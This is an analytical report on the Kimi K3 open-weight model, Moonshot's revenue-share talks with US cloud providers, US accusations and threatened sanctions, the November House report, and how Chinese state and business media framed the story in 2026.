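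Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gave more detail on the Arena results. In web interface work, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the broader text ranking, K3 placed above the standard version of Opus 4.8 and tied with GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios published on launch day and warned that tests from the first few hours might overstate how reliably the model would do ordinary work. The Artificial Analysis result, which Reuters was still citing in late August, makes it less likely that the early impression was a fluke.

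Tian's word "comparable" is fair if "top-tier" includes very strong American models that had recently lost the top position. Opus 4.8 had been at the frontier "just weeks ago", as Axios put it, but Anthropic had since released Fable 5, the most advanced model on general sale when K3 came out. K3 was level with the former leaders and ahead of every other model in programming web interfaces, but Moonshot's own launch post placed it behind the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI overall. Tian's phrase "industry-leading" is therefore right about web interfaces but too generous about the rest.

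According to Fortune, Moonshot claimed in a press release that K3 had "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis found K3 roughly equal to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Arena found it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in text. Global Times deserves some credit for printing the outside evaluations rather than the company's claim.

Both experts' claims about price hold up when K3 is compared with Anthropic's Fable, but neither expert mentions that other Chinese models are cheaper. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, which is 30% of the $50 that Anthropic charges for Fable, but about 3.4 times the price of GLM-5.2 and 17 times the price of DeepSeek V4. Liu said K3's "prominent cost advantages" suited American companies that watch their costs. A company that cares mainly about cost would probably start with one of the other Chinese models, and Amazon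 was already selling several of their predecessors.

The comparison with Fable also favours K3, because Fable is the stronger model. It would be fairer to compare K3 with the models it equalled. Axios wrote that K3 was "not the bargain" people expected from China and that its price was closer to those of Anthropic's mid-tier models. It put the price at roughly $12 per million tokens but didn't explain how it calculated this. Moonshot's list prices would average out to that figure if a customer used three output tokens for every new input token.

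Prices per token can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. K3 would cost more than Fable on a task where it needed more than 3.3 times as many output tokens. The revenue share that Tian praises would also push the price up. To keep $15 per million output tokens after giving Moonshot 30%, a cloud company would have to charge about $21.40, which is still less than half the price of Fable but nearly five times that of GLM-5.2.

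With those adjustments, the experts' claim about value for money holds up fairly well when K3 is compared with the best American model. K3 was somewhat less capable but much cheaper, and many businesses would accept that tradeoff.

### Does a revenue share align interests?

The most useful point from either expert was Tian's contrast between revenue sharing and one-time licensing. With a one-time licence, the cloud company pays Moonshot a fixed sum and carries the risk that nobody uses the model. Moonshot then has less reason to help if customers run into trouble. With a revenue share, Moonshot earns only when customers use K3, so it has a reason to fix faults and help the host run the model well. The cloud company also risks less at the start. Tian's view is consistent with his earlier written answers, in which he expected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to call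 on one another and divide the income according to the tokens used.

He also thought K3 would help the clouds keep corporate customers and make better use of their servers. The first benefit is plausible, because customers who want K3 can otherwise go to Fireworks or DigitalOcean. The second depends on demand, because K3 needs many chips, which cost money even when nobody is using the model. A host with idle chips and steady demand for K3 would gain, but one whose chips were already busy with other models might not.

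Moonshot's interests and the cloud companies' align only partly. Both would rather sell K3 than sell nothing. But if a customer will spend $100 on either K3 or another open-weight model that costs the same to run, and the other model's developer takes no cut, a 30% share for Moonshot means the cloud company earns $30 less by selling K3. A higher share would give the cloud company more reason to recommend the other model.

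Moonshot has a similar conflict because it also sells K3 directly. On its own service, it receives the full $15 per million output tokens but pays for the computing. A host charging the same price would pay Moonshot at most $4.50, and Moonshot would have no computing costs. When Moonshot lacks the chips to serve a customer, as it did in the rush after the launch, the host's payment is money it would not otherwise earn. But it may prefer to serve the customer itself when it has spare chips.

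The two difficulties that Tian conceded, data management and token measurement, make each other harder to solve. SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon's rule against sharing customers' inputs and outputs with developers is part of what it offers to companies worried about privacy, so Amazon has a strong reason to keep it. But the less Moonshot can see of that data, the more it has to trust Amazon's count of the tokens that determine its payment. An arrangement like the one on Microsoft's platform would also require an auditor to reconcile two sets of records, because Fireworks runs the model while Microsoft sends the bill.

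Moonshot could accept token totals without seeing the underlying text, or the parties could pay an outside auditor to inspect the records confidentially. Either would probably work, though each has drawbacks. A one-time licence fee, which Tian presented as the old-fashioned alternative, would not require counting tokens.

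## Was there a rift between Washington and American business?

Americans argued over Chinese AI models in the summer of 2026, but there were officials and companies on both sides. Some officials wanted to punish Chinese developers, and Anthropic was pressing for curbs too. Other officials championed open-weight models, as did most of the technology industry, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The government had carried out few of its threats, so the three cloud companies were not defying any ban when they talked to Moonshot.

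### The case against Moonshot

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the first threat on 21 July, five days after Moonshot announced K3 (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). He wrote on X that he supported open-source AI, but that it gave nobody permission to take American intellectual property. He named sanctions and the trade blacklist as possible penalties. According to Caixin Global (2026), the English-language service of the Chinese business magazine Caixin, the penalties depended on the theft being confirmed.

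The two accusations that Michael Kratsios made against Moonshot on 22 July, of distillation and of illegally acquiring chips, would need quite different proof.

Distilling Fable would have meant sending it a very large number of prompts, so much of the evidence would be in Anthropic's account records. Those records could show who sent the prompts, how they paid, and whether thousands of accounts were behaving like one customer, but outsiders can't check them unless someone publishes them. On 24 July Caixin's *美财政部威胁制裁中国模型 硅谷200家企业联名反对* (2026) noted that the US government had not yet released any specific evidence. In November the chairmen of two House committees gave a little more detail in a report on the House Homeland Security Committee's website. They wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using "proxy networks and fraudulent accounts" to harvest the outputs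 of American models, but that sentence doesn't name Moonshot.

Moonshot's denial covers only the source of K3's performance, so it could be true even if the company had trained on some of Fable's outputs, provided they contributed little. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW (*US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground*, 2026) that much of K3's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it, which is also compatible with some distillation. China's Commerce Ministry went further than the company and said the American allegations had no basis in fact or law.

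The GB300 chips in the second accusation belong to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Kratsios stated as fact that Moonshot acquired the servers but said only that it "likely" used them in training, so proof that Moonshot had them would not settle how it made K3. Moonshot could help its case by saying which chips it used, but it had not done so by the time it published the weights (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

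Global Times could fairly have called the accusations unproven. "Groundless" claims more than anyone outside the two companies and the government could know.

President Trump made the broadest threat. DW reported on 23 July that he was threatening to block American access to Chinese models. But a White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and said there had been no serious discussion of a blanket ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

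### What the government had done by December

The US government had not publicly sanctioned or blacklisted Moonshot by early December 2026, and it had not banned Chinese models. The threatened measures would have affected a hosting deal differently.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Likely effect on a US cloud hosting K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions on Moonshot | Threatened in July, not imposed | Could stop all payments to Moonshot |
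| Trade blacklisting of Moonshot | Threatened in July, not imposed | Would restrict exports to Moonshot, but not use of its model |
| Ban on Chinese models | Threatened in July, then played down | Could end hosting altogether |
| Action on smuggled chips | Formal inquiry opened; seven companies blacklisted in November | None directly |

The trade blacklist is less of a danger to hosting than it sounds. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains that under the November listings, anyone supplying a listed company with items covered by American export rules needs a licence, which officials refuse by default. The listing restricts what goes to the company. Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, was already on the list, and Amazon had been selling access to two of its models since February. A blacklisting might still have complicated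 a deal with Moonshot, for instance if Amazon's engineers wanted to send it controlled software while setting up K3. Treasury sanctions would have been much more serious, because they can block the payments that a revenue share requires.

All seven companies that the Commerce Department added in November are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Six are affiliates of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that investigators suspected of routing restricted Nvidia chips to China, and the seventh is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Officials cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot, and Kratsios had said that Moonshot used chips in Thailand, but neither shows that these companies supplied Moonshot.

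Moonshot's absence from the list doesn't clear it either. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to it. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. If it would delay listings that its own officials had approved, its failure to act against Moonshot is little indication of how strong the evidence is.

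### What the companies asked for

The start-up letter that Global Times cited came from the Little Tech Association, a newly formed lobby group. On 22 July, the day Kratsios accused Moonshot, the association wrote to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios on behalf of nearly 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the Swiss privacy company Proton. The signatories wanted targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, or, in the words of the association's director, Harry Godfrey, "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration* reported their main argument, that stopping American firms from downloading Chinese models would make American start-ups less competitive without stopping the models from spreading elsewhere.

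Suhail Doshi, who founded the start-up Particle and belongs to the association, predicted that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die". He was probably exaggerating, because programmers can often switch models with few changes, but some young companies might not survive paying Anthropic's prices. Still, the letter is much better evidence of a conflict with Washington than the cloud talks are, because its signatories asked named officials not to do what the president had reportedly threatened.

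Larger companies made a more cautious argument. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an industry letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces in full. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, DoorDash and all three cloud companies that later negotiated with Moonshot. Fireworks, Together AI and DigitalOcean, the smaller hosts of K3, also signed. Anthropic, Airbnb and Anysphere are not on the list.

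The letter doesn't mention China, Moonshot or K3. Its signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They ask Washington to give start-ups more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They concede that developers can't take weights back after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They defend distillation as a normal part of AI development but accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. They want the government to address those efforts with targeted legal and commercial rules.

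Bessent could have agreed with much of this. A company could sign the letter and still support sanctions on a Chinese developer that had stolen from an American one.

The letter's timing made it more pointed than its wording did. Fortune (2026) reported Huang's post as an attack on a potential ban, and Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, a coding company that had signed the letter, told the magazine that a ban would set an "awful" precedent. Huang had also argued for embracing Chinese AI and thought the government was exaggerating the influence of Chinese models. Nvidia therefore disagreed openly with the White House, beginning a month before anyone reported the cloud talks.

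Other companies had already built tools with Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, on computers in the United States. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one of Airbnb's assistants handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Nolan reported two more cases in the week of the Reuters story. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns the news agency, had adapted Qwen to review documents, a task for which it previously used Anthropic's Claude. Harvey, a legal technology company whose backers include OpenAI, had built its newest model on K3. These companies are stronger evidence of demand than the three cloud companies, which were still negotiating.

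It is harder to say how common such choices were. In a letter, Republican Senator Cotton cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Ramp's July figure for businesses paying for platforms that offer such models was 6.1%. The two figures measure different things, since start-ups are not typical businesses and can run open models without paying such a platform. Even so, the gap is so large that neither figure should be used alone to measure "market reality".

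### Divisions on both sides

Anthropic, an American business, had accused Moonshot before Kratsios did. Earlier in 2026 it wrote to members of Congress accusing Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage". So the accusations Global Times attributed to "the US side" came partly from a company that competes with Moonshot for customers.

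OpenAI's position is less clear. The Next Web said that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models, and cited a report that the two were almost alone in the industry. But OpenAI also signed the letter on open weights, after the first group of companies. It may have wanted action against distillation but not limits on open models in general, or it may not have wanted to be seen on the unpopular side. Fortune questioned whether the big AI companies' support for keeping Chinese models available was sincere.

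Amazon and Google had interests on both sides. They have invested heavily in Anthropic and sell its models on their clouds, but they also signed the letter that Anthropic did not sign, and then negotiated with a company that Anthropic accused of theft.

These positions mostly follow from what each company sells. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI make money from models that only they can provide, while Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs chips. Cloud companies similarly earn money by running models, whoever made them. Global Times applied this reasoning only to the closed-model companies, saying the accusations were meant to protect their profits. The reasoning applies equally well to the companies interested in K3, but the newspaper treated their interest as a verdict on American policy.

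The government was divided too. While Kratsios and Bessent were accusing and threatening Chinese developers, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, publicly championed open-weight models. The June decision on the blacklist had set officials who wanted to restrict Chinese companies against an administration that wanted calm relations with Beijing. In his letter, Cotton expressed alarm about China and wanted more American open-weight models, as did the industry signatories.

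The claim that the rift was "widening" also has little support. In the nearly six weeks between the July threats and the Global Times article, the government took no public step to block K3, and a White House official played down the idea of a ban. As evidence of persistent pressure, the article cited only statements from July.

### What the talks say about security

A cloud company deciding whether to host K3 has to estimate how much customers will pay, what the chips will cost, and whether the government might intervene. It doesn't have to decide whether Moonshot stole from Anthropic, or whether the United States would be safer without Chinese models. If a revenue share helped Moonshot build a model that criminals later used to break into hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the contract. The companies' interest in K3 is therefore good evidence that it is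 commercially valuable, but it does little to show that the security concerns are mistaken.

Early talks are even weaker evidence of a rift. A company can open negotiations to find out what the other side wants, and its lawyers or security staff may then reject the terms.

Hosting in the United States addresses one security concern, because customers' prompts need not go to China. A model could still contain hidden flaws, and a revenue share would add another concern by sending money to Moonshot. Airbnb and DoorDash had used Chinese models without paying a Chinese developer, so their use did not raise the concern about payment.

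Tian contrasted "political narratives" with "industrial rationality", but a purchase can be rational for the buyer and still create a risk for everyone else. To show that this risk is large, officials would need evidence about what the models do and how people misuse them. Two committees of the House of Representatives tried to provide some in November.

### The House report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China opened a joint investigation in April 2026, three months before K3. The Homeland Security Committee's announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax among the developers whose models worried the two committees. The committees published their report, "Beijing's AI Playbook", on 20 November.

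The committees used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as case studies. They requested documents and briefings from all three and reviewed written answers and internal evaluation records. They also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics. This gave them good information about how three companies use Chinese models, but not about how many others do the same. The committees describe the cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive".

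Their findings on demand closely match those of Global Times. They found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track. They attributed the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance near that of the best American systems. They also found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands".

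Global Times treated demand as a reason for Washington to give way, but the committee chairmen saw it as a reason to act before companies become dependent. They compared Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning from Congress because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), put the argument more crudely, with a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted".

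The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. As the chairmen point out, models are harder to trace than equipment because anyone can copy, adapt and rename them. But removing the network equipment took years, while they estimate that replacing a model can take months of work. The difficulty of switching also depends on how a company uses the model. Airbnb has trained a Chinese model for its own support cases and would have to train any replacement too. A business that uses K3 through a cloud company's standard interface could switch much more easily.

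Moonshot's licence fits the committees' argument about dependence better. The chairmen write that commercial terms are changing as adoption grows, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They don't name K3 in that passage, but its licence has such a clause. Their fourth finding is that Chinese developers distribute open weights as part of a deliberate national strategy, and that "the monetization phase has begun". On this reading, a cheap product would start to become expensive when Amazon or Microsoft agreed to share revenue with Moonshot. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot had spent heavily on K3, was about to list its shares and needed income. Both could be true, since a company can pursue profit and serve a government's strategy at the same time.

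The chairmen also describe attacks on South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is a serious risk, but rules for American cloud companies would do little to reduce it because attackers can download the model's weights themselves.

The committees made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for checking where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components inside a product. The committees also recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Under those restrictions, a cloud company would lose some potential K3 customers but could still sell the model to most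 private businesses.

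## How had Chinese state media covered Kimi K3 before the cloud talks?

Apart from the cloud deal itself, most of what Global Times used on 31 August had already appeared in Chinese state media in the previous six weeks. Some of the material was older than K3. On 24 April the state broadcaster CGTN reported that the Foreign Ministry had called American accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories "utterly groundless" (*China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson*, 2026). On 9 July, a week before K3's launch, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told a Brazilian outlet that open-source AI was "humanity's common asset" and named DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as examples, according to the ministry's transcript. When Moonshot announced K3, journalists could fit it into arguments officials were already making.

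### The launch and the two editorials

Global Times first covered K3 on 17 July as news from the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai that day. Zhang Weilan's launch report cited a CNBC story that American companies were increasingly adopting Chinese models, and quoted a Renmin University professor who did not want a handful of closed models to monopolise AI. But Zhang also wrote that "objective gaps still remain", and reported Moonshot's admission that K3 lagged behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in user experience. The 31 August article had no such caveats.

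Three days later, the paper's editorial *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026) presented K3 as evidence for an open "Chinese approach" to developing AI, distinct from "the West's more closed pathways". It argued that downloadable weights give developers everywhere a shared starting point, and that small businesses benefit, including American ones. It added that Western containment had failed and had even sped up Chinese innovation, and that nobody could have made K3 by simply copying Western models.

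The writers are more candid about China's weaknesses than Global Times was in August. They concede that China has not reached "comprehensive superiority" and that the United States keeps significant advantages in closed models, chips, talent and commercialisation. They also had a political reason to be modest, since they suspect that talk of a Chinese victory may be a pretext for tighter chip embargoes. They treat the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) as an exaggeration. The Chinese version uses the word *pengsha* (捧杀), which means ruining someone by overpraising them, while the English version has only "hyperbolic and exaggerated praise". Otherwise the two versions make the same case.

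State outlets quickly republished the editorial, and a reader who saw it in several places could easily mistake one newspaper's opinion for several. A state portal posted the Chinese text at 8:34 a.m. on 20 July, and People's Daily Online posted the English text three minutes later. The next day, People's Daily Online's Japanese site ran a version under the same headline, translated, and a China Daily site ran the English text.

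China Daily's own editorial, *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026), appeared late that evening. It calls for AI that serves humanity, but most of it accuses OpenAI and Anthropic, which it calls "essentially a duopoly", of asking Washington to protect them from competition. It cites two Americans as evidence. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written on X that distillation could not explain away K3's performance, and had urged the administration to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. David Sacks had said that the closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition".

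On 31 August Global Times made a similar charge and attributed it to unnamed analysts. China Daily made the charge more convincingly by naming a person with a stake in the outcome and quoting what he asked for. But Ball's posts don't show why officials accused Moonshot. The contrast between open China and closed America is also oversimplified, since OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have released open-weight models too.

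On the same evening, China Daily praised K3 for being cheap in an editorial and for being expensive in a business report. The editorial put its price at a third to a fifth of that of comparable American models. In *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026), the business report, last updated 38 minutes earlier, Li Jiaying pointed out that K3 cost far more than its Chinese rivals, including nearly three times as much per output token as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Li presented the high price as a welcome break from price wars among Chinese developers. Both comparisons are fair, but either one alone gives a misleading picture of K3's place in the market. Li also covered the planned Hong Kong listing, which Global Times left out in August.

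### After the American accusations

The coverage became more combative after reports that American officials were considering a ban. In a Global Times article on 21 July, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang Yiyi (2026) set out most of the later argument about a rift. Drawing on the technology analyst Ma Jihua, Zhang described American companies' use of Chinese models as "a natural market choice" that Washington was unlikely to be able to stop. Ma also thought that Washington feared losing its "rule-setting power", a point similar to Tian's later remark about a Chinese model entering American channels "as a rule-setter". Unlike the later article, Zhang's included evidence that the US government was divided. Axios' sources had said that officials worried about stifling innovation had blocked earlier attempts at restrictions. The Russian state outlet Sputnik picked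 up the story in *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026).

The next day Global Times responded to Bessent's sanctions threat in *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), in which Chinese experts complained of "groundless claims". These experts may not be fully independent of one another. On 21 July Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, had told the paper that Chinese AI does "not depend entirely on US computing resources" and that American companies benefit from Chinese models. On 22 July the industry analyst Xiang Ligang made the same two points in the same order and nearly the same words. The reporters may have reused a paraphrase, or the experts may have shared a talking point.

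The 31 August article closes with a statement that foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian made on 23 July. The French news agency AFP had asked him about a White House official's accusation that Moonshot covertly copied an American company's most advanced model. Lin said that AI development in China "comes from greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and a vision of "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 23, 2026*. He called on all countries to take a people-centred approach and develop AI for good. He also said that China opposes "politicizing and instrumentalizing trade and tech issues" and that such actions "will only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests".

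Lin did not deny the accusation or mention Moonshot or distillation. His first sentence was almost identical to one he had used in March, when asked about a report that praised the Chinese AI industry. Much of the second came from his answer on 20 July about the Shanghai conference. Global Times introduced the statement in August as "addressing relevant US allegations", but half of it was general material about Chinese AI that Lin had used before anyone asked him about Moonshot.

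Wording similar to his third sentence soon appeared elsewhere. On 27 July China's Ministry of Commerce, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, objected to the American habit of "politicizing and instrumentalising" technology and trade. Six days later the trade scholar Li Yong told Global Times that American politicians were trying to "politicize and instrumentalize companies' normal business decisions".

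Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* led with the Commerce Ministry's charge that the threats were a typical form of "AI hegemony". CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, described the ministry's statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* as the government's first direct response to the claims about Moonshot. According to CSET, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. A Global Times editorial had made a similar defence, denying copying and pointing out that Western developers also train on Chinese content. The second point does not address Kratsios's allegation, which concerned secretly collecting a rival's model outputs rather than training on public web pages.

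Xie's video explainer, *How China's Kimi K3 shocks US AI industry*, covered the same events mainly as a contest. It was made for Newsgd, an English-language news site in Guangdong province. The video opens with Elon Musk's one-word verdict, "Impressive", then cites a fall of more than $100 billion in Nvidia's market value and the Guangdong origins of the founders of both Moonshot and DeepSeek. Xie mentioned the distillation accusation but countered it with the argument from Kimi's supporters that Anthropic had released its latest model only days before K3. That argument is weak because Kratsios named Fable, which Axios says was released in June, two to six weeks before K3.

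In *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2*, an article for the Taiwanese technology outlet Digitimes, Li (2026) wrote that Chinese officials, state-backed media and policy commentators saw the scrutiny of K3 as part of a broader American effort to contain Chinese open-weight AI. This description fits that week's Global Times articles well but China Daily's coverage less well, since China Daily's editorial writers mostly blamed two companies and its business reporter wrote about prices and the share listing.

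### Developing countries, then American companies

Xinhua aimed its main feature on K3 at poorer countries. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), dated 29 July, argued that models like K3 could close a global "intelligence gap", while the closed approach of Western companies was creating an oligopoly. It reported that Singapore's government-backed AI programme had chosen Qwen for its latest regional model, that Malaysia had announced a national AI system running on DeepSeek, and that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. This is real evidence of adoption, but of models smaller or older than K3. Few users in poor countries could get access to the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for running K3.

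Xinhua also seems to have inflated one of Moonshot's figures. The Beijing Municipal Government reported a roughly 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over the previous Kimi model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. Xinhua wrote that the company had increased computing efficiency "by 250 percent", which would be a 3.5-fold improvement.

Global Times covered American companies again on 2 August in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), by Chu Daye, about a letter from the House inquiry. Xiang called the investigation "brazen interference in companies' normal commercial decisions" and warned that it might raise costs for American companies and consumers. That could happen if the inquiry deterred companies from using cheaper models, but the lawmakers had so far only asked for information, and DoorDash said it looked forward to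 engaging with them. Chu included DoorDash's reply and mentioned the lawmakers' national security concerns, though Li Yong dismissed those concerns as a pretext. The 31 August article mentioned neither the concerns nor Li's dismissal of them.

Chu also quoted Lin as opposing "technological blockades" and dated the remark to 16 July, but did not include the question Lin was answering. The ministry's transcript from that day shows that the state broadcaster CCTV had asked him about the Shanghai conference and a claim in The Economist that Chinese open-source AI was a trap.

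On 11 August, Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published *Chinese AI Wows the World with Continuous Innovation* (Gong, 2026), which collected praise from eight Western news outlets. Gong quoted Axios saying that America's commanding lead "is gone", the kind of claim that Global Times had warned its readers about three weeks earlier. Gong's defence against the distillation charge was more cautious than "groundless", because the experts it relied on said that distillation alone could not explain the recent Chinese breakthroughs, which leaves open the possibility that it helped.

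### Four frames and their conflicts

Four frames recur in this coverage: open Chinese models break a closed Western monopoly, the United States is trying to contain China, American restrictions hurt American companies, and Chinese success comes from self-reliance. In the table, "in part" means that a frame appears but is only a minor part of the argument.

| Date | Piece | Openness against monopoly | US containment | Costs to American firms | Self-reliance |
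|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Global Times launch report | Yes | No | No | In part |
| 20 July | Global Times editorial | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| 20 July | China Daily editorial | Yes | In part | No | No |
| 20 July | China Daily business report | No | No | No | No |
| 21 July | Global Times on a possible ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 22 July | Global Times on sanctions | In part | Yes | In part | Yes |
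| 23 July | Lin Jian's statement | In part | In part | No | Yes |
| After 22 July | Newsgd explainer | No | No | No | No |
| 27 July | Xinhua on the Commerce Ministry | No | Yes | No | No |
| 29 July | Xinhua feature | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 August | Global Times on DoorDash | In part | Yes | Yes | No |
| 11 August | Science and Technology Daily | Yes | In part | In part | Yes |
| 31 August | Global Times on the cloud talks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

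Of the earlier articles, the one from 21 July is most like the article on the cloud talks. Both combine all four frames, start from an American or British news report, and end with Lin's comments on self-reliance.

The coverage's emphasis on self-reliance fits awkwardly with its strong interest in American approval. Global Times said in its July editorial that the value of Chinese AI "needs no definition from others", but Gong then defined that value almost entirely by reference to others, and Tian treated American purchases as a vote on Chinese models. The two ideas are compatible if self-reliance means building a model without foreign suppliers, since a country can do that and still export. But Moonshot had not said which chips it used for K3, and Zhou and Xiang claimed only that China does not depend *entirely* on American computing.

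K3's openness became harder to praise after 27 July, when Moonshot published a licence that requires large hosts to negotiate before they sell access. Xinhua said developers could freely use K3 for "internal research or end-user product creation", which is accurate but omits the terms for hosting. By the end of August, Global Times was praising a deal that would give Moonshot up to 30% of the revenue from a model the paper had called a shared starting point for the world's developers. A company can reasonably publish its weights and charge large hosts, but it is then also selling a product, like the closed-model companies that the paper accused of protecting their profits.

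The state press also claimed national credit for K3 while complaining that Washington had politicised an ordinary product. In July, the Global Times wrote in an editorial that K3's success "does not belong to a single company alone" and attributed China's AI breakthroughs partly to "strategic deployment at the national strategic level". The House committees could have quoted that editorial to support the argument in their report of 20 November 2026 that Chinese open-weight releases serve a national strategy, although state support for AI is not the same as ordering Moonshot to release its weights.

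## How did other Chinese outlets report the talks and what followed?

Chinese business and technology outlets mostly focused on the money, asking why American cloud companies would pay for a model they could download and whether Moonshot could get 30%. A state-owned Chinese magazine asked much the same, so the contrast with Global Times was not simply between state and commercial media. On 21 September, several outlets reported that Amazon was selling access to K3 and that revenue sharing had begun, but they gave no percentage and named no source for the revenue-sharing claim.

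### The first two days

Three Chinese items based on the Reuters report appeared within half an hour on the afternoon of 26 August. At 4:34 pm the portal Sina carried *曝月之暗面正就Kimi K3与微软、亚马逊、谷歌开展收入分成谈判* (2026), from the technology site IT Home, which credited Reuters and its three unnamed sources. At 5:02 pm Internet Info Agency (2026), whose English page otherwise carries car news, published a one-paragraph version that credited nobody. It kept the warning that the talks were at an early stage but dropped "up to" from the 30%, which made the demand seem firmer than the sources had described. It also left out the American accusations, so readers would not have learned from it that officials might object.

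凤凰网 described a Chinese company taking its business onto the American clouds' home turf, and said the main difficulty in the talks was how to divide the money. It reported the blacklist threat, the distillation accusation and Moonshot's denial. It ended with the company's planned share listing, and suggested that the real test had moved from the model's performance to how traffic and revenue are divided.

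A day later, the American edition of Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), a Hong Kong newspaper, came closer to the wording that Global Times would use. *月之暗面洽三大雲端巨頭 分潤最高30%* (2026) said that Moonshot was pressing ahead despite American political pressure. Global Times wrote on 31 August that the talks "come despite persistent US political pressure". Reuters had already noted that the talks were going ahead despite officials' criticism, so neither paper need have taken the idea from the other. But Sing Tao Daily used the pressure to describe Moonshot's determination, while Global Times used it to introduce a rift between Washington and industry.

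### Can Moonshot charge for an open model?

字母榜 (Zimubang), which publishes commentary on technology companies, posted its long analysis at 4:05 pm on 31 August, six hours before Global Times published its article. Both outlets could draw on the same Reuters report and July accusations.

字母榜 even began with a similar contrast, writing that over the past month Moonshot had sat down at two American "tables", one where the government was discussing how to restrict it and one where technology giants were discussing business with it. It then listed what Bessent and Kratsios had said, including the claim about Nvidia servers, and gave Moonshot's denial in a sentence. It didn't call the accusations groundless, say what motivated them, or treat the business talks as a judgment on the government's efforts to restrict Moonshot.

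It spent most of its length on why a company that has already released its weights should be able to take up to 30% of the revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

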